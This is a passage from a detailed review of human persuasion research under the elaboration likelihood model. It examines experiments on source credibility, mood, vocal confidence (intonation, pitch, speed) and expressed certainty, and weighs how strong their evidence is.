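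Two other explanations fit that detail better. The students may have noticed the quality of every essay equally well but judged an attractive author more harshly for a bad one because they had expected more. They did rate the attractive author of a weak essay below the unattractive one. Or the author's appeal may have made them more confident in whatever they thought, an effect called self-validation. Puckett and colleagues did not vary how much the students were thinking, and a wider gap alone isn't enough to tell which explanation is right. Of the two 1983 experiments, Heesacker and colleagues' provides better evidence for this role because it at least compares people who were likely to differ in how much they thought.

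In *Persuasion by Causal Arguments*, Tobin and Raymundo (2009) later tested a more specific kind of expertise. They had an expert in the relevant field present strong or weak arguments about causes, and varied whether the expert was also good at working out causes. When the source had this skill, readers processed the arguments carefully and strong arguments persuaded them more than weak ones. All of the sources knew the subject, so general expertise can't explain the difference. The match between the source's particular skill and the kind of argument seems to have mattered.

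Distrust of a source can also make people think harder about its message. Petty, Fleming and colleagues (2002) discuss research in which people who doubt a source's honesty scrutinise the message because they still want to be right and can no longer take the source's word for it. Expertise and trustworthiness are both usually counted as parts of credibility. If low expertise reduces scrutiny and low trustworthiness increases it, then "credibility" is too broad a label for predicting whether people will think more or less, and an experimenter who varies both together may find no effect.

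### Whether the reader already agrees

The experiments so far do not show whether an expert usually makes people think more. Clark, Wegener and colleagues (2012), in *Source Expertise and Persuasion*, argued that this depends on whether people already agree with the message. The usual explanation is that people scrutinize experts more because their information is likely to be accurate and so worth attention. Clark and colleagues proposed that people also do it to find out how well their own view will stand up.

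A student who opposes comprehensive exams has a reason to read carefully if she learns that the Carnegie Commission favours them, because she can expect a serious case against her position. A high school class is less of a threat, so she can skim its report. A student who supports the exams can relax when the Commission argues for them, because he can trust it to make the case well. He may worry that the high school class will argue badly, so he reads its report more closely.

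In two studies, Clark and colleagues found results consistent with this. People scrutinized messages from experts more than messages from non-experts when they disagreed with the position, and did the reverse when they agreed. The sources had also created different expectations about how strong the opposition or support would be, and these expectations accounted for the effect on scrutiny. Clark and colleagues thus supplied what the fourth postulate leaves out, by predicting which way scrutiny would go and for whom, and by measuring the belief that was supposed to be responsible. However, their mediation analysis shows only that expectations and scrutiny moved together, which is weaker evidence than assigning people to the expectations directly.

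On their account, Heesacker and colleagues found that credibility increased scrutiny because their students opposed the proposal. With a proposal the students liked, the researchers might have found that credibility reduced scrutiny and drawn the opposite conclusion about experts in general.

It may also explain the result that was hardest to fit into the model at the start, Sternthal, Dholakia and Leavitt's finding that a less credible source could be more persuasive among people who already leaned towards the position. Clark and colleagues' theory predicts this if the arguments were strong, because supporters would read the less credible source's message more carefully and find more in it to like. Sternthal and his colleagues offered a related explanation, that people who see their side poorly represented feel a need to think up support for it themselves. The two explanations make different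 predictions when the arguments are weak. Closer reading should then make the less credible source less persuasive, while people who supply their own arguments should still agree with the position.

### Credibility as a bias

Chaiken and Maheswaran studied this question experimentally in *Heuristic processing can bias systematic processing* (1994). They used a rival theory, the heuristic-systematic model, in which people can apply a rule of thumb and weigh the arguments at the same time. Systematic processing is close to what Petty and Cacioppo call elaboration, and heuristic processing is close to relying on certain cues. Researchers who use either model cite the experiment.

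The students read a description of a new telephone answering machine. For half of them it came from *Consumer Reports*, a magazine that tests products, and for the others it came from a sales pamphlet from the discount chain Kmart. The description was either clearly strong, clearly weak, or a mix of good and bad points that made it hard to say how the machine compared with its competitors. Half of the students had reason to think that their judgement would carry weight, and the other half that it would hardly count. These combinations made twelve groups.

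Among the students who thought their judgement hardly counted, only the source affected how much they liked the machine. They liked it better when the description came from *Consumer Reports*, whether the description was strong, weak or mixed. In the elaboration likelihood model's terms, credibility acted as a cue here, as Petty and colleagues had also found with the ten-year exam.

Among the students who thought their judgement counted, the result depended on the message. When the message was clear and contradicted what the source's reputation suggested, the source had no influence. Readers who can see for themselves that the machine is poor don't need to rely on the reputation of *Consumer Reports*. When the message was clear and did not contradict the source's reputation, source and content influenced attitudes independently.

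With the mixed message, source and content again both influenced the students' attitudes, but the credible source now also improved attitudes indirectly, by making the students' thoughts about the machine more favourable. A student who knew that the description came from *Consumer Reports* might dwell on the machine's good points and decide that the bad ones were minor. The same description in a Kmart pamphlet could leave her wondering what the shop had left out.

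Credibility affected thoughts when people were thinking hard and the evidence was open to interpretation, but not when the evidence was clear, as we would expect if credibility biases thinking. Because Chaiken and Maheswaran varied ambiguity and importance in the same experiment, their result is much harder to explain in another way than a simple finding that expert sources lead to more favourable thoughts. If students had only been writing down thoughts to justify an opinion they had reached by trusting the source, the students who were hardly thinking should have done so too.

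Only part of the source's influence on the attentive students came through their thoughts, though. The rest affected their attitudes directly. Chaiken and Maheswaran can explain this easily, since in their theory people keep using rules of thumb while they think. Petty and Cacioppo can explain it less easily, although their sixth postulate lets cues keep some influence. The students may also have reasonably counted *Consumer Reports* as evidence, since the magazine tests products and its name therefore bears on whether a claim about an answering machine is true. In that case credibility served as an argument, and the experiment cannot distinguish this from credibility acting as a cue that still had some influence.

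*The role of mood and message ambiguity* (1994) put students in a happy or sad mood to change how they thought, and gave them a strong, weak or ambiguous message from a highly credible source. When the message was ambiguous, the source influenced the sad students more than the happy ones, and it biased the sad students' thoughts. This agrees with Chaiken and Maheswaran's finding that a source can bias thoughts when the message is ambiguous. It is less direct evidence about credibility, because the experiment did not include a less credible source for comparison.

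### Attractiveness as an argument

The case for the argument role rests on a result that Petty and Cacioppo did not expect. In their 1981 study, *Issue Involvement as a Moderator of the Effects on Attitude of Advertising Content and Context*, students saw an advertisement for a shampoo. The experimenters varied the arguments for the shampoo, the attractiveness of its endorsers, and the students' involvement with the product. If attractiveness were only a cue, it should have mattered less to the more involved students, but it mattered about as much to both groups.

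Petty and Cacioppo proposed that the endorsers' looks played a different role in each group. An uninvolved student may like a shampoo a little more because a good-looking couple is in the picture. An involved student who wants to know whether the shampoo works can look at the couple's hair. In their view, the photograph was an argument for her, as the picture of the mountains was for the teenage smokers in the Calboro example.

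The explanation is sensible, but Petty and Cacioppo arrived at it after seeing the data. Looks would also have had the same effect at both levels of involvement if they were a cue that involvement had failed to weaken. Petty and Cacioppo could have tested their explanation by having the same endorsers also advertise a different product, such as a dictionary. If the explanation is right, involved students should have ignored the endorsers' looks in that advertisement.

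The later experiment with famous athletes in *Central and Peripheral Routes* partly supports this role. Its advertisement was for a disposable razor, and fame in sport is little evidence of how well a razor shaves, which fits the endorsers' weaker influence on the more involved readers. The two experiments together could mean that an endorser still influences careful people only when something about the endorser bears on the product. But one experiment varied looks and the other varied fame, and they used different products and different students, so the comparison is suggestive at best. The experiments on sources support this role the least of the five.

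### Learning about the source afterwards

In the experiments above, people generally knew who the source was when they received the message. Tormala, Briñol and Petty varied this timing in *Multiple Roles for Source Credibility Under High Elaboration* (2007). They encouraged all participants to think carefully, and told some about the source before the message and others afterwards.

When people learn only after reading a message that its source is credible, this can't have changed how they read it, but it can still affect persuasion through self-validation. A reader who learns that the source is an expert may conclude that the information was sound and that her thoughts based on it were therefore sound.

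Tormala and colleagues found that a source's credibility affected careful readers' attitudes whether they learned about the source before or after the message, but by different processes. When people learned about the source first, credibility biased their thoughts, making them more or less favourable. When they learned about it afterwards, credibility changed how confident they were in the thoughts they already had. A study that measured only attitudes would have missed this change in credibility's role.

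Self-validation can also make a credible source less persuasive than an unreliable one when the arguments are weak. An expert source makes the information behind readers' objections seem reliable, whereas readers might assume that an unreliable source didn't know of better arguments. Tormala, Briñol and Petty reported this reversal in an earlier article, *When Credibility Attacks* (2006). This reversal is the best evidence that the source's credibility does more than act as a cue or create a favourable bias, because either of those would have helped the weak message.

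There are at least two explanations for why experts sometimes persuade less than non-experts. Clark and colleagues propose that people skim a message when an expert agrees with them, and so miss some of its good arguments. Tormala and colleagues propose that when people have read a message carefully and found it weak, learning that it came from an expert makes them more confident in their objections. The explanations apply to different readers and different messages, so an experiment could support either, both or neither.

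The main weakness is that, as in the head-nodding experiment, the experimenters measured people's confidence in their thoughts but did not manipulate it, so the evidence that confidence affected attitudes is only correlational. People who learned about the source late may also have gone back over the message and reinterpreted it. Their thought lists might not show this, especially if they wrote them before learning who the source was.

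### One variable at two levels of thinking

The clearest test of a single variable in different roles concerns mood rather than the source. In *Positive Mood and Persuasion*, Petty, Schumann and colleagues (1993) reported two experiments on how a good mood affects people who are thinking a lot or a little. The first compared people with high and low need for cognition, and the second varied the relevance of the message.

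In the second experiment, students watched a television programme that contained an advertisement for a pen. Some saw a situation comedy, which put them in a good mood, and others saw a neutral documentary. The experimenters told half of the students that they would later choose a pen as a gift, so the advertisement was useful to them. The other half expected to choose a different kind of product.

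A good mood made attitudes more favourable at both levels of thinking. Among students who were thinking carefully, those in a good mood also listed more favourable thoughts, and these thoughts accounted for the change in attitude. Among students who were not thinking much, mood changed attitudes without making the listed thoughts any more favourable. So mood appears to have biased thinking in the first group and served as a cue in the second, a difference that could not be seen from the attitudes alone.

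This directly demonstrates the postulate, because the process changed while the variable, the message and the size of the effect stayed much the same. Petty (2015) has since applied the same scheme to emotions in general.

Thought lists call for even more caution than usual here, because the conclusion about the less involved students depends on finding no link between mood and thoughts. Students who barely paid attention may have written down only a few vague thoughts, which would make a real link hard to detect. It would help to know whether their thoughts were otherwise meaningful, for example whether they varied with the quality of the arguments.

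The effect of rhetorical questions, like that of mood, depends on how much people would otherwise think. In their 1981 article, Petty and colleagues describe an experiment by Petty, Cacioppo and Heesacker that used questions such as "Wouldn't this raise standards?" in place of "This would raise standards." The questions made people think more about the arguments when the topic mattered little to them. When the topic mattered a lot and people were already thinking, the questions interfered with their thinking. The questions played the same role in both cases, influencing the amount of thinking, but in opposite directions.

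### How the experiments dealt with elaboration

The best evidence for the postulate comes from experiments that assign people to think either more or less. Four of the eight main studies above do this within a single experiment: the studies of exams, shampoo and the answering machine, and the second of the two mood experiments. Heesacker and colleagues, like the first mood experiment, relied on a trait people already had. Tormala and colleagues kept everyone thinking at a high level and varied the order of events. In the remaining two studies, Puckett and colleagues and Clark and colleagues inferred how much people were thinking from how they responded to the arguments.

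Inferring the amount of thinking is less of a problem in the last two experiments, because they test whether expertise makes people think more. The amount of thinking is their result, so it could not be fixed in advance. But the model places this role in the middle of the elaboration continuum. To test that, an experimenter would need to set at least three levels of elaboration likelihood and show that the source changed scrutiny at the middle level and not at the ends. The four studies that set elaboration used only two levels each. That design is well suited to separating a cue from a bias or an argument, but it is poorly suited to finding an effect that should appear only between those levels.

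Adding a third level of one variable would increase the number of groups in the 1981 exam experiment from eight to twelve. Each group would have needed at least a hundred students, instead of eighteen, to detect differences between gaps of the size found there, 0.2 to 0.4 standard deviations.

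## Experiments on how confident a speaker sounds

Most experiments on sources looked for one or two roles, and each used its own variable, topic and audience. Since the mid-2010s, a group that includes Joshua Guyer, Thomas Vaughan-Johnston, Leandre Fabrigar and Pablo Briñol has looked for all five roles in a single variable, how confident a speaker sounds. Their work is the fullest test so far of the multiple-roles postulate for expressed confidence, meaning any sign of how sure a source is. Petty, one of the model's inventors, co-wrote some of the papers.

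### Making one speaker sound more or less sure

Confident people speak differently. In their 2021 review, Guyer and colleagues describe an experiment by Scherer and others in which speakers told to read a passage confidently spoke louder and faster and paused less. Brennan and Williams (1995) recorded people answering trivia questions aloud. When the answers were wrong, people let their pitch rise at the end twice as often as they let it fall. Listeners judged the speakers with falling endings to be more confident. Listeners therefore have some reason to trust a falling pitch more than a rising one.

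To study the effect on persuasion, the group records one person reading a passage and edits the recording digitally. Several of the experiments use Praat, a program for analysing and altering speech. The editor can speed up or slow down the recording, or raise or lower its pitch, which is how fast the vocal folds vibrate, measured in hertz (vibrations per second). The editor can also change the pitch of only the last word in a sentence, which alters the intonation. A sentence that ends on a lower pitch sounds like a statement, and one that ends on a higher pitch sounds more like a question.

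Earlier experimenters often asked a speaker to talk faster or to sound more certain. The speaker may then also become louder or change pitch, so the experimenter can't tell which change mattered. Digital editing can change one feature of the voice while keeping the speaker, the words and the other features the same.

### A cue for distracted listeners, a bias for careful ones

*Speech Rate, Intonation, and Pitch* (Guyer, Fabrigar and Vaughan-Johnston, 2019) reports the main test of the cue and bias roles. Listeners heard a passage on the benefits of phosphate-based laundry detergent. The first experiment assigned 394 people to eight groups that combined fast or slow speech, falling or rising intonation, and high or low elaboration. The second and third, with 412 and 397 people, varied elaboration and vocal pitch.

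The experimenters varied how much listeners elaborated by changing both their ability and their motivation to do so. In the pitch experiments, the high-elaboration groups sat in a semi-private space without distractions, and the experimenters made them feel personally responsible for their judgement. The low-elaboration groups memorised an eight-digit number to recall later. The experimenters also told them that the researchers might discard their answers and would probably never read them. Afterwards, all listeners reported their attitudes, rated the speaker and listed their thoughts.

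Fast speech, falling intonation and low pitch each made the speaker sound more confident, and the more confident a speaker sounded, the more favourable the listeners' attitudes were. Among careful listeners, confidence made thoughts about the detergent more favourable, and those thoughts accounted for the change in attitude, as expected if confidence biases thinking. Among distracted listeners, confidence changed attitudes without making thoughts more favourable, as expected if it acts as a cue. Petty, Schumann and colleagues had found the same two patterns for mood, using an advertisement for a pen.

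The result held for three properties of the voice and in three fairly large samples, and the experimenters assigned people to think more or less. In the two pitch experiments, they also found that none of the other impressions of the speaker they tested explained the results better than confidence.

However, the experiment did not vary argument quality, so it had no direct measure of how closely each group was listening. The evidence for whether confidence acted as a cue or biased listeners' thoughts comes entirely from the thought lists, which people wrote after giving their attitudes. As in the mood experiment, the distracted listeners may also have had too few thoughts for an effect to show. Listeners rated the speaker after giving their attitudes too, so some may have called him confident because they already agreed with him.

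Two studies from other laboratories are consistent with parts of this account. Chebat and colleagues (2007) found that listeners to whom bank cards mattered little liked a recorded bank card advertisement better when the voice was fast, loud or low in intonation. Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2003) used a cover story to make people listen closely to an advertisement for a health supplement. Faster speech made their thoughts more favourable, and those thoughts accounted for their attitudes. Each study covered only one end of the elaboration continuum, so neither could show the role of the voice changing with elaboration.

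According to the seventh postulate, the careful listeners' new attitudes should have lasted longer and resisted attack better than the distracted listeners'. When Guyer and colleagues wrote their review, they knew of no study that had tested this with confident and unconfident speakers.

### When a confident voice is an argument

The same review describes two experiments, led by Vaughan-Johnston, that tested the argument role by changing the topic. Participants heard a recording about a programme that would teach people either to speak with confidence or to take good photographs. Editing made the speaker's voice either low and fast or high and slow. To keep elaboration high, the experimenters led participants to believe that only a few people were taking part and that each answer was therefore especially important.

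Listeners heard the low, fast voice as more confident whatever the topic. That voice made them like the public-speaking programme more but did not affect how much they liked the photography programme. The first experiment tested Canadians listening in English, and a second with native Spanish speakers gave the same result.

This is better evidence for the argument role than the shampoo experiment, because the researchers changed the variable's relevance on purpose instead of using relevance to explain the results afterwards. A simple cue should have helped both programmes. But the review reports the pattern without sample sizes or test statistics, so it is hard to judge how precisely the experiments estimated the lack of an effect on the photography programme.

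That lack of an effect is also hard to reconcile with the group's other findings. In the 2019 experiments, careful listeners thought more favourably about detergent when the speaker sounded confident, although a speaker's confidence is no more relevant to detergent than to photography. If confidence biases careful thinking, it should have helped the photography programme at least a little. Under the model, a bias needs evidence that people can read in more than one way, and the photography message may have been clearer than the detergent message. Nobody appears to have measured how ambiguous the two messages were. An experimenter could test this explanation by writing a clear and an ambiguous description of the photography programme and checking whether the confident voice helps only the ambiguous one.

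### Intonation and the amount of thinking

The cue, bias and argument experiments held listeners at either the low or the high end of the elaboration continuum. Vaughan-Johnston et al. (2024), in *Falling Vocal Intonation Signals Speaker Confidence and Conditionally Boosts Persuasion*, tested the middle, where the model predicts that a variable can change how much people think. They expected listeners to decide that a confident speaker was worth the effort of listening to. Sounding confident should then make strong arguments more persuasive, and weak arguments either no more persuasive or less so.

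In their first experiment, 277 students at a Spanish university heard an argument for taxing junk food. The experimenters said only that "some provinces in Spain" were considering the tax, so that students could not tell whether it would affect them. The strong message said the tax would pay for a number of healthy-lifestyle programmes, and cited an Oxford professor and the Spanish Diabetes Association. The weak one said the tax would partly fund programmes for a small number of citizens, and relied on sources such as an unnamed college student. In 12 of the 22 sentences, the editors raised or lowered the pitch of the last word by 35 hertz, so about one word in 23 was different.

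A small change in intonation altered how confident the speaker seemed. On a seven-point scale, students rated his confidence at 5.55 with falling intonation and 4.82 with rising intonation. They found both versions equally easy to understand, so the change probably did not affect their ability to follow him.

In the second experiment, 321 Canadian students heard a woman's voice present a different proposal, under which students would work part-time for their university in return for lower tuition fees. The third used the junk food tax again, with 447 online workers in Britain, and varied whether 25 or 75 per cent of the sentences had an altered ending. The table shows how much falling intonation changed average attitudes on a seven-point scale, compared with rising intonation, and the gap between strong and weak arguments for each voice.

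| Experiment | Effect of falling voice, strong arguments | Effect of falling voice, weak arguments | Gap, falling voice | Gap, rising voice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: junk food tax | +0.38 | −0.24 | 0.82 | 0.21 |
| 2: work for lower fees | +0.38 | −0.47 | 1.57 | 0.71 |
| 3: junk food tax, 75% of sentences | +0.40 | −0.36 | 0.69 | −0.07 |
| 3: junk food tax, 25% of sentences | +0.19 | +0.47 | 0.39 | 0.67 |

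In the first three rows, the gap is much wider for the falling voice, as expected if that voice led listeners to scrutinize the message more. The gains and losses nearly cancel, so on average intonation made almost no difference to persuasion.

The difference between the gaps was significant in each of those rows, but only just in the first (p = 0.042, where 0.05 is the usual limit). But only the second experiment showed that the falling voice both significantly helped strong arguments and significantly hurt weak ones. In the other two, the help for strong arguments narrowly missed significance, and the harm to weak ones missed it by more.

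The second experiment also gave more direct evidence about thinking, because the students listed their thoughts. Two judges who didn't know which voice each student had heard marked each thought as relevant to the message or not. They marked 76 per cent of thoughts as relevant with the falling voice and 67 per cent with the rising voice. Students' attitudes also followed the favourability of their thoughts more closely when the voice fell.

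Either scrutiny or self-validation could produce both that closer link and the wider gap, since people who trust their thoughts more will also rely on them more. The share of relevant thoughts is more useful for telling the two apart, because self-validation should leave the thoughts themselves unchanged. But Vaughan-Johnston et al. raise the possibility that the share changed because a rising voice is odd enough to make people think about the speaker instead of the proposal.

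### Which voice changed the scrutiny

All three experiments compared a falling voice with a rising one, and none included the speaker's unaltered voice, so they can't show whether the confident voice made people think more than usual or the unconfident voice made them think less.

Several details suggest that the difference between the voices came more from the unconfident one. In the first and third experiments, listeners rated the intonation from 1 (mostly falling) to 7 (mostly rising). They put the falling voice close to the midpoint of 4 and the rising voice clearly above it, so the falling voice may have sounded fairly ordinary. In the second experiment, the editors lowered the pitch of words by 15 or 20 hertz for the falling voice but raised it by 35 or 75 hertz for the rising voice, so the rising voice departed further from the speaker's normal one. In the third, raising the share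 of altered sentences from 25 to 75 per cent barely changed the falling speaker's rated confidence (5.50 and 5.43) but lowered the rising speaker's from 4.84 to 4.30.

If the unconfident voice caused most of the effect, someone with good arguments would need to avoid sounding doubtful but might gain little from sounding surer than normal. Adding the unaltered recording to each design would have settled the question, but it would have required two more groups.

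The last row of the table does not fit the others. With only a quarter of the sentences altered, the falling voice did at least as well with weak arguments as with strong ones and did not widen the gap between them. This is much like the invented results for a cue, although the effect on weak arguments was not quite significant (p = 0.061) and the effect on strong ones was far from it. Vaughan-Johnston et al. conclude that intonation affects scrutiny only once the share of sentences carrying it reaches a threshold between 25 and 50 per cent. That estimate comes from comparing experiments with different listeners and topics, and only the third experiment varied the share directly.

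### Weak points in the intonation experiments

Vaughan-Johnston et al. did not preregister any of the three experiments, so there is no public record of the predictions and analyses they planned before seeing the data. They report that in the second experiment they first expected the size of the pitch change to matter as well, but dropped that prediction when ratings showed that listeners could not tell large changes from moderate ones. They also stopped recruiting for that experiment earlier than planned, for practical reasons. The results may still be right, but p-values close to 0.05 are less reassuring when researchers could have analysed the data in other ways.

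The evidence that perceived confidence explains the effect is weaker than the evidence for the effect itself. If perceived confidence is the explanation, falling intonation should raise the speaker's rated confidence, which should then help strong arguments more than weak ones. This second link was not significant in the first two experiments. It held in the third, but the analysis of attitudes was significant only when the researchers left out the listeners who heard the 25 per cent versions.

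In the first experiment, the researchers also asked students how likely they were to vote for the tax or collect signatures for it. The voice did not affect the gap between strong and weak arguments on these questions. It did in the third experiment, where 75 per cent of the sentences had altered endings, so the effect may appear in intentions only when the manipulation is stronger. Intentions also depend on things other than attitudes, such as what a person's friends would think.

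A reviewer worried that asking about attitudes and confidence in the same session could have hinted at the hypothesis. The researchers therefore played the recordings from the third experiment to 96 other students, who each rated only the speaker's confidence or only the quality of the arguments. These students still heard the falling voice as more confident and the strong arguments as better. This shows that the manipulations worked without hints, but it doesn't rule out that the main participants received them.

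Finally, the researchers pooled the three experiments with a fourth, unpublished one, in which the gap between strong and weak arguments did not differ significantly by intonation. With or without the unpublished study, falling intonation widened the gap overall, and confidence accounted for part of the effect. Falling intonation still helped strong arguments, but it significantly reduced the effect of weak ones only when the researchers left the unpublished study out. The safest reading is that a more confident voice helps strong arguments at moderate elaboration and gives weak ones no advantage. Whether it harms weak arguments is uncertain.

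The pooled analysis may not include all of the group's experiments. *Investigating Multiple Roles of Vocal Confidence in Persuasion*, Guyer's 2016 doctoral thesis at Queen's University in Canada, describes an experiment on several degrees of intonation at moderate elaboration. The manipulation worked only partly, and he found no evidence for his proposed mechanism. It isn't clear whether this was the unpublished study, an earlier analysis of data published in 2024, or a separate experiment. If it was separate, the pooled analysis leaves out another null result.

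### Speed changes what listeners can follow

Speed is more complicated than intonation because it affects listeners' ability to think about a message as well as their motivation. Very slow speech may bore them. Guyer, Vaughan-Johnston and colleagues (2024), in *Vocal Speed and Processing of Persuasive Messages*, argued that earlier studies of fast speech had conflicting results because most compared only two speeds. They predicted that as speech got faster, listeners would scrutinize the message more up to a point, and then less.

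In their first experiment, which began as part of Guyer's thesis, 332 Canadian students heard the proposal about working for lower fees at four speeds between 113 and 197 words a minute. The speaker's natural speed was about 174. Rated confidence rose from 2.95 at the slowest speed to 4.70 and then 5.89, and fell to 5.39 at the fastest. The difference in effect between strong and weak arguments was small at the slowest speed, largest at 148 words a minute, and smaller again at the two fastest. The share of relevant thoughts rose from 56 per cent to 81, then fell to 75.

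The half-point fall in confidence at the top of the range is a little suspicious, because the two fastest recordings differed by only five words a minute, which listeners could hardly have noticed. Something else about the edited recording may have contributed.

The researchers preregistered a second experiment, with 313 Spanish students and three speeds, but they had predicted a straight-line effect, not a curved one. The gap was about the same at the slow and natural speeds and shrank when they sped the voice up by 15 per cent. They then combined these two experiments with four others, totalling 3,958 people. Across all six, speed had a significant curved effect on the gap (p = 0.031) but no straight-line effect. Not every experiment showed the curve on its own.

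The pooled data were large enough to compare explanations. Listeners who said they could follow the speaker well showed a gap of 1.15 points between strong and weak arguments, against 0.80 for those who said they could not. The curved effect of speed disappeared once the researchers accounted for how well listeners could follow. Higher perceived confidence also went with a wider gap, but more weakly, and the effect of speed remained after the researchers accounted for it. Listeners who reported more motivation had a narrower gap, the opposite of what a motivation explanation would predict. Guyer and colleagues concluded that speed changes scrutiny mainly by changing how well people can follow, not by making the speaker seem sure.

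Speaking speed is a poor tool for studying confidence because, although a fast voice reliably sounds more confident than a slow one, it can also be harder to follow. If a fast, confident speaker makes people less critical, an experimenter could easily credit the confidence when the listeners just couldn't keep up. Intonation is safer in this respect because it did not change how well listeners understood the speaker.

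### Whether confidence raises or lowers scrutiny

In a review before 2024, Guyer and colleagues suggested that at moderate elaboration a confident voice could make people think either more or less carefully. If it made them think less carefully about strong arguments, it could reduce persuasion. In Vaughan-Johnston's three experiments, people scrutinized the message more when the voice was more confident.

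The contrast is less clear than these dates suggest. The review had already reported an early result from a conference paper, that falling intonation made strong arguments more persuasive and weak ones less so. That experiment used much the same tuition proposal as the second experiment of 2024, and the two may share data. The review's evidence that vocal confidence can lower scrutiny came from very fast speech, as in a 1986 study by Moore and colleagues, which made strong arguments less persuasive and weak ones more so. Later work on speed suggests that listeners in such studies scrutinized the arguments less because they were struggling to follow, rather than because the speaker seemed sure.

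None of these experiments has shown that a confident-sounding speaker makes people think less about a message. But they have not ruled it out, and there is good reason to expect it in some audiences. Clark and colleagues found that people scrutinise experts more when they disagree with them and less when they agree. If listeners treat confidence as a sign of expertise, a student who already likes the idea of working for lower fees might scrutinise a confident speaker's argument for it less. Vaughan-Johnston et al. cite this research as one possible explanation of their own result, but they did not divide their listeners by prior opinion. An experiment that did could find that confidence raises scrutiny among opponents and lowers it among supporters. The average across both groups would then depend mostly on how many of each took part.

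They favor the explanation that a person who sounds sure takes a social risk, because being wrong has worse consequences for a confident speaker than for a hesitant one. On this account, the risk makes the speaker worth listening to, and the effect should weaken once listeners have caught the speaker in a confident mistake. They mention this as a likely limit but did not test it. They also expect the effect to differ in settings where people interpret confidence differently. A speaker who declares everything firmly may seem domineering in a conversation, and in Australian English, rising intonation at the end of a sentence does not necessarily signal doubt, since speakers also use it to check that the listener has understood.

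### Confidence that carries over to the listener's thoughts

The group has one experiment on whether a speaker's confidence validates listeners' thoughts. As Guyer and colleagues describe it, participants read a passage for or against comprehensive exams and listed their thoughts. They then heard the same passage in a confident or an unconfident voice, listed their thoughts again and rated how sure they were of them. The confident voice made attitudes more positive after the favourable passage and more negative after the unfavourable one. The voice would produce the same pattern if it acted as a cue, because a more persuasive speaker moves people further in whichever direction the speaker argues. The evidence for self-validation is therefore that the ratings of thought confidence accounted for the effect, while the favourability of the thoughts did not.

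In *Pitch as a Recipient, Channel, and Context Factor*, Guyer, Briñol and colleagues (2023) varied pitch without having people listen to a speaker. They had 183 students write down positive or negative thoughts about comprehensive exams and then read them aloud in a lower or higher voice than usual, supposedly to test recording software. Another 240 students typed their thoughts on a keyboard that gave a low or high tone with each stroke, and 269 listed thoughts about their own academic abilities while low or high background music played. In all three experiments, low pitch made people's thoughts influence their attitudes more. But in the first two, pitch did not change how confident students said they were in their thoughts. The 2021 review, which appears to describe the same two experiments, had reported that thought confidence accounted for the results. The published data show that people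 relied more on their thoughts when pitch was low, as self-validation predicts, but not that greater confidence was the reason.

### Speakers who use their own voices

Edited recordings isolate one feature of a voice, but real speakers change several at once. Van Zant and Berger (2020), who worked independently of Guyer's group, let speakers choose how to change their voices. According to Scientific American's *How "Paralinguistic Cues" Can Help You to Persuade*, they had people record the same review of a television either normally or while trying to persuade the listener to buy it, for a chance at a gift card if they succeeded. Listeners who heard the persuasive delivery liked the television more, even when the researchers told them the manufacturer had paid for the review.

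In a later experiment, speakers reviewed emotion-recognition tasks they had just done, and listeners said whether the speaker was trying to persuade them. A persuasive delivery persuaded even listeners who recognised the attempt. Listeners heard these speakers as more confident, and the speakers reported trying to sound that way. In the last experiment, Van Zant and Berger also measured how likeable, competent and dominant the speaker seemed. The best explanation for the effect of a persuasive delivery was that speakers who sounded confident also seemed to like the product more.

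This supports the link between a confident voice and persuasion, using natural speech and a different laboratory. It is weak evidence about roles, because the effects that Scientific American reports do not come from comparing groups with different levels of elaboration, or strong arguments with weak ones. A listener who concludes that the reviewer really likes the television could be using her enthusiasm as a cue. He could also reasonably treat it as evidence about the television, which would make it an argument, or he could read the rest of the review more favourably because of it.

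The two programmes' results also differ on pitch. When Van Zant and Berger's speakers tried to persuade, they raised their pitch and volume, and listeners found them more confident. Guyer, Fabrigar and Vaughan-Johnston found that raising a recorded voice's pitch made it sound less confident. The louder delivery may have outweighed the higher pitch, since people tend to raise their pitch when they speak louder. If so, listeners judge a speaker's confidence from the whole voice, and editing one feature of a recording may not have the same effect as a person changing that feature in ordinary speech.

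## Experiments on certainty put into words and numbers

The voice experiments changed how a speaker sounded but kept the words the same. In writing, a source has to express certainty through words or numbers. A reviewer may declare that she is certain, a columnist may hedge, and a forecaster may put a percentage on a prediction. Persuasion researchers study how such statements change attitudes towards a product or proposal. Researchers who study advice and testimony ask whether people believe a sure source more than an unsure one, and whether they are right to do so.

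### Experts who admit doubt

Karmarkar and Tormala (2010), in *Believe Me, I Have No Idea What I'm Talking About*, argued that the effect of certainty depends on who expresses it. People expect experts to be more certain than amateurs. A restaurant critic who admits doubts about a meal, or an amateur who has none, violates that expectation, which may make readers more interested in the review. Karmarkar and Tormala called this the incongruity hypothesis and found support for it in three experiments. Experts drew more interest and were more influential when they expressed uncertainty, as did non-experts when they expressed certainty.

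In the elaboration likelihood model, this is a claim about how much readers think. They should scrutinize a review more closely when an amateur expresses certainty and less closely when an expert does. Closer scrutiny would make a review more persuasive only if its reasons were good.

In *Uncertainty, expertise, and persuasion* (2024), Løhre, Chandrashekar and colleagues repeated the second experiment, which used a restaurant recommendation, with 1,018 people. Their study was a registered report, meaning that a journal reviewed the plan before they collected any data. Certainty made the non-expert's recommendation more persuasive by 0.10 standard deviations, which could easily be chance. It made the expert's more persuasive by 0.28 (confidence interval 0.03 to 0.52), although the hypothesis predicts that certainty should make an expert less persuasive. Across both kinds of reviewer, the gain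 was 0.18.

Løhre and colleagues repeated only one of the three experiments, so the hypothesis may still hold in some settings. But their result deserves more weight than the original one, and it suggests that a sure reviewer is slightly more persuasive whether or not she is an expert. It doesn't show which role certainty played, because they varied the reviewer's expertise, her certainty and the reason she gave for it, but not the quality of her arguments for the restaurant. Certainty could have acted as a cue, biased readers' thinking or served as a relevant argument.

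### Tag questions from a dean and a schoolchild

Blankenship and Craig (2007), in *Language and persuasion*, varied the quality of the arguments in their study of tag questions, such as "isn't it?" at the end of a statement. Earlier researchers had grouped these with hedges and hesitations as signs that a speaker lacks power and confidence. Blankenship and Craig doubted that this was always so, because judges, lawyers and doctors use tag questions too. In one set of court recordings, the officials used more of them than the defendants did.

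Blankenship and Craig had 154 psychology students read an editorial in favour of comprehensive exams. Half of the students believed the dean of the university had written it, and half believed a local high school student had. The editorial contained three strong or three weak arguments, and either five tag questions or none. The researchers did nothing to make the students read especially closely or carelessly, so under the model, the wording could change how much they thought.

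Without tag questions, the dean's strong and weak arguments had almost the same effect, with average attitudes of 4.62 and 4.43 on a nine-point scale. With tag questions, the averages were 5.87 and 3.68. This wider gap would be expected if the questions made students scrutinise the dean's arguments more closely. The high school student's tag questions lowered the average attitude from 5.46 to 4.48 but did not significantly change the gap between strong and weak arguments.

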